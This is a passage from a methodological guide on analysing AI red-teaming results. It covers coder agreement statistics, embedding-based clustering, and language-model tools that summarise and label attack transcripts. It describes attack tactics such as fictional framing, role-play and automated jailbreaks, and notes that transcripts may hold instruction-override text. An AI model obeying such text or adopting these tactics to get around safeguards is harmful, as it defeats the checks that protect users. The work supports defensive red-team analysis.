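One alternative, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, removes the effect of rarity. For two coders and a yes-or-no code, it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, which is 0.92 in both columns. That seems too high for the rare code, since it hides how seldom the coders picked out the same attempts. For a possible new hazard, publishing the first three rows of the table beside the kappa is more informative.

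Small samples also make kappa unstable for rare codes. If the coders both read a random 200 attempts, about six should be on monitoring. If each coder applies the code to six attempts, kappa is 0.83 when they have five in common and 0.66 when they have four. Analysts can get a steadier estimate by adding more suspected monitoring attempts to the sample, but the code will then be more common than in the full set, and the kappa won't be comparable with one from a random sample.

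### Several tags, missing labels and coders who skip

Fleiss' kappa doesn't work for a scheme like Anthropic's, where a reviewer could choose two tags. Moons and Vandervieren extend it by treating each category as a separate yes-or-no question. They calculate observed and chance agreement for each category, add up the differences, and divide by the largest total possible. Analysts can weight the categories so that, for example, disagreement over child abuse counts for more than disagreement over rude jokes. The method also gives a kappa for each category, which red-team analysts should report because a good overall score can hide poor agreement on one category.

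Krippendorff's alpha, another option, compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It can treat ratings of 3 and 4 as closer than ratings of 0 and 4, and it works with missing labels.

Missing labels are common in this work because reviewers need to be free to refuse a disturbing transcript. Anthropic showed its reviewers a preview of each conversation and let them skip it. It paid them at least $20 an hour instead of setting quotas, and limited the task to a small group who could talk to each other and to the researchers on a shared channel. In a survey that used a scale from 0 to 4, the reviewers' average ratings of their feelings were 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive".

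These results are reassuring, but they come from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people, and someone who found the work distressing may not have answered. Coders are also likely to skip the worst transcripts, so the agreement score may reflect the milder ones.

### Finding out why coders disagree

A kappa is one number, and coders can disagree for very different reasons.

| Cause | How it shows in the data | What to do |
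|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One coder differs from the rest even on clear cases, or labels a repeated attempt differently the second time | Mix repeats and known cases into the work; retrain or replace the coder |
| Vague definition | Many coders split over one code, and their reasons rest on different readings of it | Reword the entry and recode the attempts |
| Missing expertise | Coders split on technical attempts, but specialists agree with each other | Send these attempts to specialists |
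| Overlapping categories | The same two labels keep competing | Add a boundary rule, or redraw the categories |
| Different values or experience | Coders read the rule alike and apply it consistently, but groups of them reach different answers | Keep every label, and have whoever owns the policy decide |

To tell these apart, analysts need to know which label each coder chose and why. Suppose that in 55 of the 80 disputed attempts, the coder who didn't choose "Covert monitoring" chose "Privacy". Analysts would then examine the boundary between those two categories.

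The coders' reasons might show that one of them applied the phrase "without that person's knowledge" to a wife who knows her phone shares its location but doesn't know her husband checks it every hour. The analysts could add a sentence to the codebook saying whether the phrase covers this case. If the coders still disagreed after recoding, vague wording probably wasn't the main cause.

Agreement scores are a poor way to detect missing expertise. Three coders who don't know chemistry may all mistake a useless recipe for a dangerous one and still agree perfectly.

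### STAR and the coder's own experience

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google designed a red-teaming method around this kind of disagreement. They collected 8,360 dialogues in which 225 red teamers tried to make a chatbot break one rule of a content policy. Two annotators rated each dialogue on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and wrote down their reasons.

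The researchers chose annotators to suit the subject. Medical professionals read the dialogues on medicine, and fact-checkers read those on public debate. If a red teamer had tried to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, the annotators usually belonged to that group. When the two ratings of a dialogue were at least two steps apart, a third person read the dialogue and both sets of reasons, then gave a rating and an explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings.

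For comparison, people from outside the targeted group also rated some of the dialogues. Annotators from the group judged the rule broken in 45% of cases. The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its table gives 39%, which fits better with their separate rates of 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes. Members and outsiders differed clearly only on hate speech, at 50% against 41%. The gap of three percentage points on stereotypes could easily be chance.

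Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. If annotators are chosen without regard to background, a majority vote could override the first kind of objection, since members of a small group would usually be outnumbered.

Even with matching, Krippendorff's alpha in STAR was only 0.50, or 0.47 with two-way ratings. Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. Annotators differed over whether a story containing stereotypes broke the rule, and some blamed the attacker when a model behaved well at first but was later tricked into a harmful reply. Researchers could settle both questions in a codebook without changing who does the coding.

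### Comments that don't fit the form

Coders may also disagree because the form has no question that covers what troubles them. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Annotators judged how harmful each image was to themselves and to others, and whether it was biased, sexually explicit or violent. They could also add comments, and left 5,372.

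Many comments described something the form didn't cover. Words for fear appeared 233 times, including in comments on images that the annotators had not marked as harmful. Some people found distorted faces disturbing, although developers usually treat distortion as an image-quality fault. Others judged the prompt separately from the picture, as in "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is," which matches the distinction between the harm an attacker sought and the outcome.

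Background mattered here too, as women gave higher harm ratings than men on average, and men saw a larger gap between the harm to themselves and the harm to others. This difference barely changed when the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images. Seeing one's own group in the picture therefore doesn't explain it, and matching coders to the victims' group may miss other influences on how coders judge harm.

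The researchers also had GPT-4o label the moral concerns in the comments. Agreement was slightly lower on comments about care for others or about purity, a concern linked to disgust. This finding is shaky because GPT-4o did poorly, especially on purity, when the researchers tested it on text labelled by trained people.

Comments are more useful as leads to new codes than as a measure of how common a concern is, because a third of the annotators wrote none, while 90 people wrote more than 20 each. In *FairPrism*, Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues (2023) gave annotators of 5,000 AI-generated texts a free-text field for "other issues", and several problems recurred in it. In some texts the system insulted the user, sometimes in response to the user's own prejudice, and in others it brought in stereotypes about a group the user hadn't mentioned. The fixed questions alone would not have revealed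 these two problems, and either could become a code with a definition.

### Majority vote or every label

Once several people have coded an attempt, analysts can record the majority's label or keep all of the labels. Suppose three coders try out "Covert monitoring" on the invented set. All three apply it to 30 attempts, two to another 12, and only one to another 48. By majority vote, 42 attempts get the label, compared with 90 if analysts include every attempt that any coder gave it.

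Suppose a close rereading finds that 18 of the 48 are about monitoring. The majority vote missed these 18, perhaps because only one coder had worked with victims of domestic abuse and recognised what the red teamer was asking for. The wider count includes them, but it also wrongly includes the other 30. An analyst who kept only the majority label would have to reread the whole set to find the 18.

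Fleisig and colleagues published each annotator's judgement separately, so users can set their own threshold. They suggest flagging a text for review if one of three annotators sees a harm, or requiring two to catch only severe cases. A low threshold suits a search for new hazards, because a false alarm adds only a few minutes of reading.

Developers still need a single answer, because a model has to either help the husband or refuse. Three labels are also a small sample, and a lone dissenter may have clicked the wrong box. It seems best to store every label with its reason and put the final decision in a separate field, much as STAR did with its third rating.

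### Disputed attempts as candidates for a new category

If analysts have kept the labels, they can search them for missing categories. They collect every attempt that coders disagreed on or labeled "Other" and group these attempts by their combination of labels. Then they read each group for a feature that none of the existing definitions mentions. If they find one, they draft a codebook entry for it and ask new coders to apply it to the disputed attempts, mixed with undisputed ones so that the coders can't guess the answer.

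If the new coders agree more than the old ones did, the entry describes something people can recognise. Otherwise, the group may be just a collection of borderline cases. For example, disagreement about whether fiction counts can produce many disputed attempts that contain no new hazard.

In the monitoring example, only one reviewer read each attempt, so disagreement could not be measured. Of the 60 attempts, 60% went to "Other", 23% to "Privacy" and 17% to "Harassment". If three reviewers had tagged each attempt independently at those rates, they would have agreed unanimously on about 14 of the 60 (0.60³ + 0.23³ + 0.17³ is roughly 0.23) and disagreed on the other 46. The real number of disagreements would probably be lower, since some attempts are easier to place than others, but even half as many would be hard to overlook.

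This search can't find a hazard that every coder files under the same wrong label, so analysts still need to reread a sample of the attempts that everyone agreed on.

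## Grouping attempts by similarity of text

Reading all 38,961 of Anthropic's transcripts at two minutes each would take one person about 1,300 hours. Analysts can shorten the job by having software group similar texts. They choose which text to compare, turn each text into an embedding, sometimes compress the embeddings, and run a clustering algorithm. They then read only some attempts from each cluster, merge clusters that cover the same thing, and split clusters that mix different things.

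### Choosing and comparing the texts

The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity. To calculate it for embeddings a and b, multiply each number in a by the matching number in b, add up the products (written a · b), and divide by the lengths of both embeddings:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and perpendicular embeddings score 0. Many embedding models produce only embeddings of length 1, which makes the division unnecessary.

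Suppose an embedding had just three numbers, for how much a text is about monitoring, storytelling and explosives:

| Invented attempt | Monitoring | Story | Explosives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about reading a wife's messages | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Screenplay about reading a wife's messages | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Screenplay about building a bomb | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The monitoring screenplay has a similarity of 0.60 with the direct question and 0.64 with the bomb screenplay, so an algorithm would tend to group the two screenplays together. Style can also outweigh subject in real embeddings, although they have hundreds of numbers and few of those have such a clear meaning.

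Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, found this with political texts. They clustered newspaper articles together with summaries of congressional bills, all of which experts had already sorted into 21 policy topics. With the best of ten embedding models, only 38% of the texts landed in a cluster where their own topic was the most common. The figure rose to 55% after they removed information about the source from the embeddings. Their method removes the directions that a simple classifier could use to predict the source and changes the rest as little as possible.

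A red team that has labeled its attempts by tactic could remove "fictional frame" from its embeddings in the same way. But if most of the attempts with a fictional frame concerned one harm, this would also remove some information about that harm. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that need no labels, such as removing the direction along which the embeddings vary most. These methods improved search and clustering on average, but they seem risky in a search for new hazards because the direction they remove could reflect harm instead of style.

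Embedding less text is simpler. A whole transcript includes the story and the assistant's replies, and refusals resemble each other whatever the request was. Analysts can embed only the plain request behind each attempt, if they have written it out, or have a language model summarise the harm sought and embed the summary.

### k-means, and an early use of it

With k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm starts with k points as centres, assigns each attempt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its attempts, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It tries to minimise the total squared distance between attempts and their centres:

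total = Σ ‖x − m‖²

Here x is the embedding of an attempt and m is the mean of the embeddings in its cluster. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two texts is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so similar texts are close together. The grouping the algorithm settles on depends on the starting centres and may not be the best possible.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early set of automated attacks at DeepMind. A language model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier judged 18,444 of the replies offensive. To find out what caused the failures, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the words in each question and used k-means to sort the questions into 100 clusters.

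One cluster contained questions such as what the chatbot would do if it were invisible or could act without consequences, and the chatbot went along with the premise. This finding was useful, and the researchers suggested training on more examples of a speaker rejecting a premise. Another cluster contained questions about the chatbot's favourites, such as its favourite song lyric, curse word or part of the user's body. These questions are more alike in wording than in the harm they involve. Averaging word embeddings also ignores word order, so "I track my husband" and "my husband tracks me" would get almost the same embedding. Newer models embed whole sentences and take word order into account.

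k-means has two drawbacks in a search for new hazards. It puts every attempt in a cluster, so a strange one simply joins the nearest group. It also tends to pass over small groups because a large group contributes more to the total. Suppose the algorithm has one centre to spare. Giving it to the 60 monitoring attempts might reduce each one's squared distance by 0.5, for a saving of 30. Splitting 600 attempts at hate speech might reduce each by only 0.1, but that saves 60.

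### HDBSCAN and the minimum cluster size

HDBSCAN finds dense groups of points, and the user doesn't have to set the number of groups in advance. It raises the required density, which breaks groups apart, and keeps those that last over a wide range of densities. It labels the points outside them "noise". Unlike k-means, it can return a single cluster, or none, which is useful if the attempts don't fall into distinct groups.

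HDBSCAN's "noise" label can be misleading. In a red-team set, it marks attempts that don't closely resemble enough others, which may well include the first few examples of a new hazard. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), which applies HDBSCAN to brain recordings, warns that a segment labeled noise isn't necessarily a noisy recording.

The analyst sets a minimum cluster size. *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022) explains that when a group splits and the smaller part has fewer points than this minimum, HDBSCAN merges it back into the larger group. Another setting, minimum samples, controls how many close neighbours a point needs to count as part of a dense region. Raising either setting usually leaves more points as noise.

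In the monitoring example, suppose the analysts embed whole transcripts. The 25 attempts with a fictional frame join a cluster of other stories, including ones about bombs and drug laboratories, which leaves 35 direct requests. If the minimum cluster size is 50, these 35 can't form their own cluster, however similar they are. They will either join a larger cluster, perhaps one about phones and passwords, or be treated as noise. With a minimum of 30, they could form a cluster, but it would still lack the 25 stories. If the analysts embed the plain requests instead, all 60 may group together, which is enough even for a minimum of 50.

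A low minimum cluster size can break a dense region into many tiny clusters. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) proposes a distance threshold, called epsilon, below which clusters are not split. Analysts can then keep a low minimum for sparse regions without getting dozens of near-identical clusters in dense ones.

### Clusters of automated attacks

Zymet and colleagues used all three settings in April 2026 to analyse successful automated attacks on Meta's Llama 3 70B. They set minimum cluster size and minimum samples to 15 and epsilon to 0.25. They clustered the harmful requests, which they call queries, separately from the tactics, so that a fictional frame could not separate a request from similar ones.

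When they set the attacking software to explore widely, they found 14 query clusters and nine families of tactics. The largest query clusters were mental health (24%), fraud and cybercrime (18%) and medical misinformation (15%). The most common tactics were fictitious framing (31%) and role-playing (27%). The example they give for a cluster named "financial fraud" asks about a named businessman's Bitcoin investments, which sounds more like a privacy problem. That is a reason to read the rest of the cluster before using the name, though one example can't show that the name is wrong.

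When the researchers set the software to concentrate on what had already worked, they found 24 query clusters. They attribute the increase to the larger number of successes, 4,500 compared with 1,552. But the 4,500 successes came from only 1,052 different queries, fewer than the 1,321 that produced the 1,552. The software could reuse a successful query with a new tactic, and each of the 1,052 queries succeeded more than four times on average.

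Zymet and colleagues don't say whether they removed the repeats before clustering. If they didn't, a single query that succeeded 15 times could form a cluster of its own. The rise from 14 to 24 is therefore weak evidence that the attacks covered more kinds of harm. Analysts can avoid the problem by clustering each distinct request once and recording how often it occurred.

### What a UMAP map can and can't show

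UMAP, which Anthropic's researchers used for their 2022 map, links each point to its nearest neighbours. It then arranges the points in fewer dimensions, usually two for a map, while preserving those links as well as it can. Using more neighbours per point keeps more of the overall shape but less of the fine detail.

Readers can infer little about the data from the size of a group on the map. UMAP adjusts its scale around each point to the distance of its neighbours, so it spreads out crowded regions and pulls sparse ones together. Fifty copies of one prompt and fifty loosely related requests could therefore cover similar areas. *Understanding UMAP*, by Coenen and Pearce, describes relative cluster sizes as essentially meaningless.

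They think the distances between clusters are probably meaningless too, although the *Frequently Asked Questions* in umap-learn's documentation lists meaningful distances as one of UMAP's goals. *Exploring Urban Land Use Patterns by Pattern Mining and Unsupervised Learning* (2026) mapped 100 cities with 54 combinations of settings and random seeds, and the correlation between distances on the map and in the original data ranged from 0.52 to 0.73. The distances carried some information, but not enough to conclude that two hazards are related because they are next to each other. In an example from *ClusterGraph* (2024), a cluster near the middle of a UMAP map was far from the middle in the original data, and an apparent outlier wasn't an outlier.

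Even the groups can be misleading. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows a map on which a single class appears split in two, with another class between the parts. The paper that introduced the method, *UMAP* (2018), warns that it can find structure in random noise and advises care with fewer than 500 samples. The full set of 2,000 invented attempts is large enough, but an analyst who maps only the 240 tagged "Other" should be suspicious of clearly separated groups.

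Analysts also use UMAP to prepare embeddings for clustering. The umap-learn documentation endorses this "with care", recommends HDBSCAN over k-means, and suggests compressing to 10 to 20 dimensions. Two dimensions may be too few. In an artificial example from *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022), a clustering algorithm separated two spirals perfectly when UMAP arranged the points in three dimensions, one more than the original data had, but not when UMAP used two. Clustering in the original space or a moderately compressed one is safest, with the two-dimensional map used only as an illustration.

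### Checking the clusters

Both k-means and UMAP involve random choices, so analysts should repeat the analysis with other seeds and settings and compare the groupings. The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two groupings agree across all pairs of attempts. They agree on a pair if both put the attempts together or both keep them apart. The index corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, so identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. In the study of cities, clusters made on the flat maps scored between 0.34 and 0.61 against clusters from the original data, so relying on a map would have meant grouping many cities differently.

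The index can stay high even when a small cluster disappears. Suppose a first run puts the 60 monitoring attempts in one cluster, 200 attempts about hacking in another, and the remaining 1,740 in twenty clusters of 87. A second run merges monitoring with hacking and changes nothing else. The index is still 0.94, even though the analysts have lost the cluster they were looking for. Analysts should also track each small cluster from run to run, noting how many of its members stay together and which other attempts join them.

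It's worth testing the minimum cluster size separately. *Clustering without clusters* ran HDBSCAN with minimums from 0.25% to 12% of the data and recorded the number of clusters and the share of noise for each. For 2,000 attempts, that range is 5 to 240. A group of 35 attempts is more convincing if it appears at most of the minimums up to 35 than if it appears only at 22. But a stable cluster isn't necessarily a hazard, since the cluster of stories might be the most stable.

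An analyst then has to read the attempts. Reading ten from the centre of a cluster and ten from its edge shows what is typical and where the group stops making sense. For example, the centre of a monitoring cluster might include a man asking how to track his girlfriend's phone, while the edge might include a woman asking how to find a tracker on her own phone. The two requests share many words, but the codebook excludes the second, and an analyst who read only the centre would count the woman as an attacker.

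Analysts should also read the noise. Harandizadeh and colleagues' software left 29% of Anthropic's transcripts unassigned. At that rate, 580 of the 2,000 invented attempts would be noise, and reading them at two minutes each would take about 19 hours. A team without that much time can read a random sample or cluster the noise separately with a smaller minimum cluster size.

The last check starts from one odd attempt and needs no clusters. The analyst ranks all the other attempts by cosine similarity to it and reads the closest 30 or so. A request to read an adult daughter's email could lead to similar requests about wives and girlfriends, including some that reviewers had tagged "Privacy". Even a single attempt is worth checking this way. Perez and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs in only a few generated tests may be more common once people use the system.

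### What a cluster is evidence for

A cluster shows that some texts are similar in one embedding, under one choice of settings. It doesn't show that their writers sought the same harm. People whose attempts fall in different clusters may well have sought the same harm, as those who wrote the 35 direct requests and the 25 stories did.

One reply is that analysts use clusters only to decide what to read, and nobody mistakes them for hazard categories. This is a good defence of what Perez and colleagues did, because they used the clusters to find patterns in the questions and then looked for causes. The defence works in general if people read attempts from every cluster and from the noise, and if any published count of a hazard comes from coding the attempts.

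The reply fails when a report uses cluster sizes to measure how common each harm was, or when nobody reads the small clusters. A team that reads only the ten largest clusters excludes any hazards in the rest without having seen them. In the monitoring example, that team would probably read a few of the stories, perhaps including one about a jealous husband, and might never see the 35 direct requests.

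## Using language models to code attempts and label groups

A language model can read all 2,000 invented attempts, not just those in the largest clusters. Analysts give language models four jobs. A model may do one job well and another badly, so each job needs its own check.

| Job | What the model produces | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a fixed codebook | A code for each attempt | Whether people who haven't seen the model's codes choose the same ones |
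| Proposing new codes | A draft list of codes with definitions | Whether the cited attempts fit each code, and which attempts no code covers |
| Summarising attempts before clustering | A sentence or two per attempt | Whether the summary matches the transcript |
| Naming finished clusters | A title and a description | Whether someone who has only the title can tell which attempts belong |

Mistakes in summaries do the most damage because every later step depends on them. If a man wants to read his wife's messages and the summary leaves her out, the clustering algorithm can't use that detail to group the attempt.

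### From transcripts to titled clusters

Anthropic's Clio summarises conversations and names clusters of them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, December 2024). Anthropic built it to study how people use, and sometimes misuse, Claude without having reviewers read the raw conversations.

Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its language, number of turns or what the user wants. Software counts the turns, while a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers questions such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" in at most two sentences. The prompt instructs the model to leave out names but not to avoid harmful subjects, and includes a sample answer that describes a request for anthrax.

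Another program turns the answers to one of these questions into embeddings of 768 numbers each, and k-means groups the embeddings into clusters, which can number in the thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact number of clusters secret because knowing it could help abusers work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside the cluster that are closest to its centre. It writes a two-sentence description and a title of up to ten words that should fit the first set and not the second. This contrast is worth copying because a model given only attempts to monitor relatives might call them "privacy violations", which would fit a neighbouring cluster of requests for home addresses equally well.

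To build a hierarchy, Clio embeds the clusters' titles and descriptions and uses k-means again to group the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates across neighbourhoods and assigns every cluster to a category. It then renames each category to fit its clusters. Clio repeats these steps until the top level has few enough categories to browse.

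Clio normally discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, to protect users' privacy. Anthropic turns this filter off when it looks for misuse. A red team should leave it off too, because it would remove any hazard that only one person had thought of.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 to extract facets. They assume 2024 prices and an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. At that rate, processing Anthropic's 38,961 red-team transcripts would cost about $19. Agent trajectories are often much longer, so they would cost more.

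### Asking about the harm

The facet question largely determines which attempts are grouped together. When an attack is disguised as a request for a screenplay, asking what the user requested can group it with other screenplay requests. For a hazard taxonomy, it is better to ask "What harm would follow if the assistant complied?"

| Invented attempt | What did the user request? | What harm would follow? |
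|---|---|---|
| A man asks how to read his wife's messages | Instructions for reading messages | A man could read his wife's messages without her knowledge. |
| A man asks how the hero of his screenplay could do it | A scene for a screenplay | A man could read his wife's messages without her knowledge. |
| A man asks how the hero of his screenplay could build a bomb | A scene for a screenplay | Someone could build a bomb. |
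| A woman asks how to find a tracker on her phone | Instructions for checking a phone | None |

The answers about harm contain no story, so the similarity between the direct question and the monitoring screenplay would rise from 0.60 to 1 in the earlier three-number embeddings. Real answers would vary in wording and score a little lower, but the 35 direct requests and 25 stories could form one cluster of 60. The woman trying to find a tracker would no longer be grouped with the men who want to plant one.

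The question assumes there is a harm, so a model may invent one. The prompt should allow "none" as an answer and say that a story counts only if its method would work in real life. It should also ask who would be harmed and how, and tell the model not to use category names. Otherwise, the model may answer "privacy violation" for all 60 attempts, which would again group them with the requests for home addresses. The tactic can go in a separate facet, so analysts can still see how many of the 60 used fiction.

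### What Clio's 94% measures

To test Clio, Anthropic had a version of Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio summarised and clustered them, then assigned each cluster to one of the topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that the summaries and clusters preserved the subject of a conversation, but much weaker evidence that Clio would discover a hazard nobody had named. Clio received the list of 20 topics and only had to match clusters to it. Each topic had about 970 conversations on average, whereas a new hazard may appear in a handful. Claude had also written each conversation to fit a chosen topic, so probably few would be hard for an analyst to place. Finally, the researchers knew the correct topics and could check the results against them, but analysts who find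 a strange cluster in real data can't look up whether it is a discovery or a mistake.

Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio without giving it the topics. They found the results mostly sensible but gave no accuracy figure. In one case, Clio put a large share of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". That title is broad enough to cover these questions, but someone looking for geopolitics would be unlikely to open the category.

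A second test, more relevant to red teams, used 19,488 synthetic conversations about harmful subjects, again with the topics supplied. Accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude being evasive, both when writing the conversations and when processing them. Some topics also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

People also checked the individual steps on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, including 98% of those for conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Most errors were omissions in summaries of long conversations on several subjects, though these summaries usually kept the more harmful requests. Cluster titles were accurate for 99% of ordinary clusters and 96% of clusters of flagged conversations. Inaccurate titles for flagged conversations usually described the harm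 too generally, which is the error most likely to conceal a new hazard.

### Having a model propose codes

The simplest way to get new codes is to give a model a batch of texts and ask for categories. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 tended to respond with broad labels, such as "feminist-related" for a set of posts in which men criticised feminism. The paper's system, LLooM, divides the work into smaller steps. One model extracts quotations from each text and shortens them to bullet points, and HDBSCAN clusters these. GPT-4 then looks for patterns that connect at least some of the items in a cluster.

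For each pattern, GPT-4 writes a name and a question that tests whether a text fits it, such as "Does the example dismiss or invalidate women's fears, concerns, or experiences?" A model then answers the question for every text in the dataset, so researchers can count the pattern without relying on cluster size. A similar question about monitoring a partner's location or messages could find such attempts throughout the 2,000.

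LLooM can also run again on texts that matched no pattern, or matched only patterns so broad that they covered at least half the dataset. In the monitoring example, a second run could pick up attempts that matched no pattern in the first. But if the first run had produced a "privacy" pattern that covered 10% of the attempts, any monitoring attempts that matched it would count as covered, and the second run would skip them.

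On four datasets, LLooM's patterns covered 93% of texts on average, compared with 77.7% for BERTopic. Broad patterns raise this figure, so it is weak evidence that LLooM finds rare harms. The researchers used at most 200 texts per run to keep runs fast, and a random sample of 200 invented attempts would contain only about six on monitoring.

Rare topics are at greater risk in *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023). A person writes two sample topics. GPT-4 then reads the texts one by one and either assigns each to a topic on the list or adds a new topic with a one-sentence description. GPT-4 merges near-duplicate topics, and another model assigns texts to the finished topics, quoting each text to support the assignment. The paper tests this method on Wikipedia articles and summaries of congressional bills. On the Wikipedia articles, its groups matched human categories better than those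 of three older methods, scoring 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.64 for the best of the others.

TopicGPT also deletes topics that occur too rarely. For the congressional bills, the minimum was 10 occurrences in a sample of 1,000. If red teamers had sought a particular harm in 12 of the 2,000 invented attempts, a sample of 1,000 would contain about six of them, and TopicGPT would delete the topic even though GPT-4 had found it. Pham and colleagues advise trying different minimums. The deletion step is optional, so a red team can skip it and read the rare topics.

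### Automating grounded theory

AutoTraceGT, which Lu and colleagues published in August 2026, uses language models for all three coding stages of grounded theory. One model open-codes each agent trajectory. Another does the axial coding for each batch of 30 trajectories. A third model updates the codebook and logs every change with a reason. Once new categories become rare, a final model does the selective coding.

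The log lets people review decisions they otherwise couldn't see. In one run on software tasks, the category "edit application errors" grew from 9 supporting examples to 84 as the manager merged ten proposed categories into it. Those mergers look reasonable because the proposals all described misplaced or broken edits. A red-team analyst could use such a log to check whether the manager had merged covert monitoring into "Privacy". When the researchers set the manager to weigh adding and merging equally, rather than favor merging, the codebook had 26 categories instead of 20.

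Lu and colleagues compared AutoTraceGT's codebooks with the failure categories that experts had created for three benchmarks. Recall is the share of the experts' categories that AutoTraceGT also found, and precision is the share of AutoTraceGT's categories that matched one of the experts'. The last column shows the recall of a simpler method, in which a model read as many trajectories as it could process at once and wrote a codebook in one pass.

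| Benchmark | Trajectories | Recall | Precision | Recall in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 100 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 50 | 73.7% | 63.2% | 54.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 50 | 90.9% | 88.9% | 63.6% |

The figures are best treated as approximate, since some don't fit the reported numbers of categories. For example, 73.7% of the experts' 11 categories for GAIA isn't a whole number. Still, working in rounds found more of the experts' categories on every benchmark.

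Low precision could mean that AutoTraceGT invented categories or that the experts missed some. Two graduate students reviewed the 17 unmatched categories and judged that all of them described real behaviour. They agreed that 14 were related to failure. One was "noncompliant inaction", the failure to act that the experts' list didn't cover. At least in this comparison, the unmatched categories were mostly ones the experts had missed.

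GPT-5 decided which categories matched. The students checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.66 and 0.76, compared with 0.74). Most of their corrections changed a non-match to a match, so the reported recall may be slightly too low.

A red team should expect less from this method than the table suggests. The agents were failing at ordinary tasks without being attacked, so the codes describe behaviour such as repeating a search, most of which is harmless. AutoTraceGT also missed about a quarter of the experts' categories on two benchmarks. Lu and colleagues recommend treating its categories as hypotheses for people to review.

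### Keeping doubtful cases for people

Jha and colleagues left more of the decisions to people when they built the taxonomy for *Agent Meltdowns* in May 2026. GPT-5.4 mini read each trajectory and tagged any action relevant to security, privacy, safety or deception, including actions that turned out to be harmless. For each tag, it had to give exact evidence, a severity and its confidence. GPT-5.5 then grouped the tags into candidate categories with rules for inclusion and exclusion. Its instructions were to keep near misses and ambiguous tags for human review instead of forcing them into a category.

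The near misses are useful because they show where a category ends. In the monitoring example, they might include the father checking a six-year-old's tablet and the wife who knows her phone shares its location. If the model returned only confident matches, the people writing the definition would not see either case.

Experts then reviewed the assignments and the doubtful cases, and a model applied the draft taxonomy in a pilot. The experts checked the model's labels blind, then rewrote the severity guidance, broadened one category and split another. The final taxonomy has 13 behaviours in five groups. On 260 behaviours, the experts and the model then agreed on the category 96.5% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.963) and on severity 89.2% of the time (0.822). Building the taxonomy and classifying the trajectories cost $141.

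The high agreement shows that the model could apply definitions that people had refined for it, but not that the list was complete. The model could also flag behaviour outside the taxonomy, but it did so in only 0.05% of pilot trajectories, and none of these flags led to a new category. The earlier search may have been thorough, or the model, like a person given 13 definitions, may usually have found one that seemed to fit. Reading some of the trajectories without the definitions would help to distinguish these explanations.

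### How model-made labels go wrong

The common errors look different in practice and need different precautions.

| Error | Invented example | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | A summary says that a man installed a tracker, when he only asked about one. | Require an exact quotation and have software check that it is in the transcript. |
| Overbroad title | The 60 monitoring attempts become "inappropriate requests about other people". | Show the model similar attempts from outside the cluster. |
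| Familiar category imposed on an odd case | A request to read an adult daughter's email becomes "hacking". | Have the model describe the harm before it sees the codebook. |
| Refusal | The model returns an apology instead of a summary. | Record the refusal and give the transcript to a person. |
| Shared blind spot | One model writes the attacks, judges the replies and labels the results, and never treats checking a wife's phone as harmful. | Use people and models from other developers for some of the steps. |

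Quotations help only if somebody checks them. LLooM's developers acknowledge that it doesn't verify that its quotations are exact or that its bullet points reflect them. A model can also quote an attempt exactly and still code it wrongly, so software that matches quotations against the original text can catch invented words but not misreadings.

Refusals are easy to overlook because they are usually few. If a model refused to summarise 40 of the 2,000 attempts, the analysts would lose only 2% of the set, but that 2% could include the most serious requests. Refusals also resemble each other, so a clustering algorithm that receives them as summaries may group them together. Many red-team transcripts also contain text written to override a model's instructions. A labelling model might follow that text, so it should have no access to tools, and software should reject any output in the wrong format.

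Errors shared by every step are the hardest to detect, because the steps that should catch a mistake repeat it. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of the monitoring attempts. If their errors are independent, 0.8% (0.2³) of the attempts will get past all three. If one model does all three checks and tends to miss the same attempts each time, the share could stay near 20%. Clio's synthetic tests have a version of this weakness, because Claude models wrote the conversations, summarised them, named the clusters and assigned them to topics.

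### A plan for checking the labels

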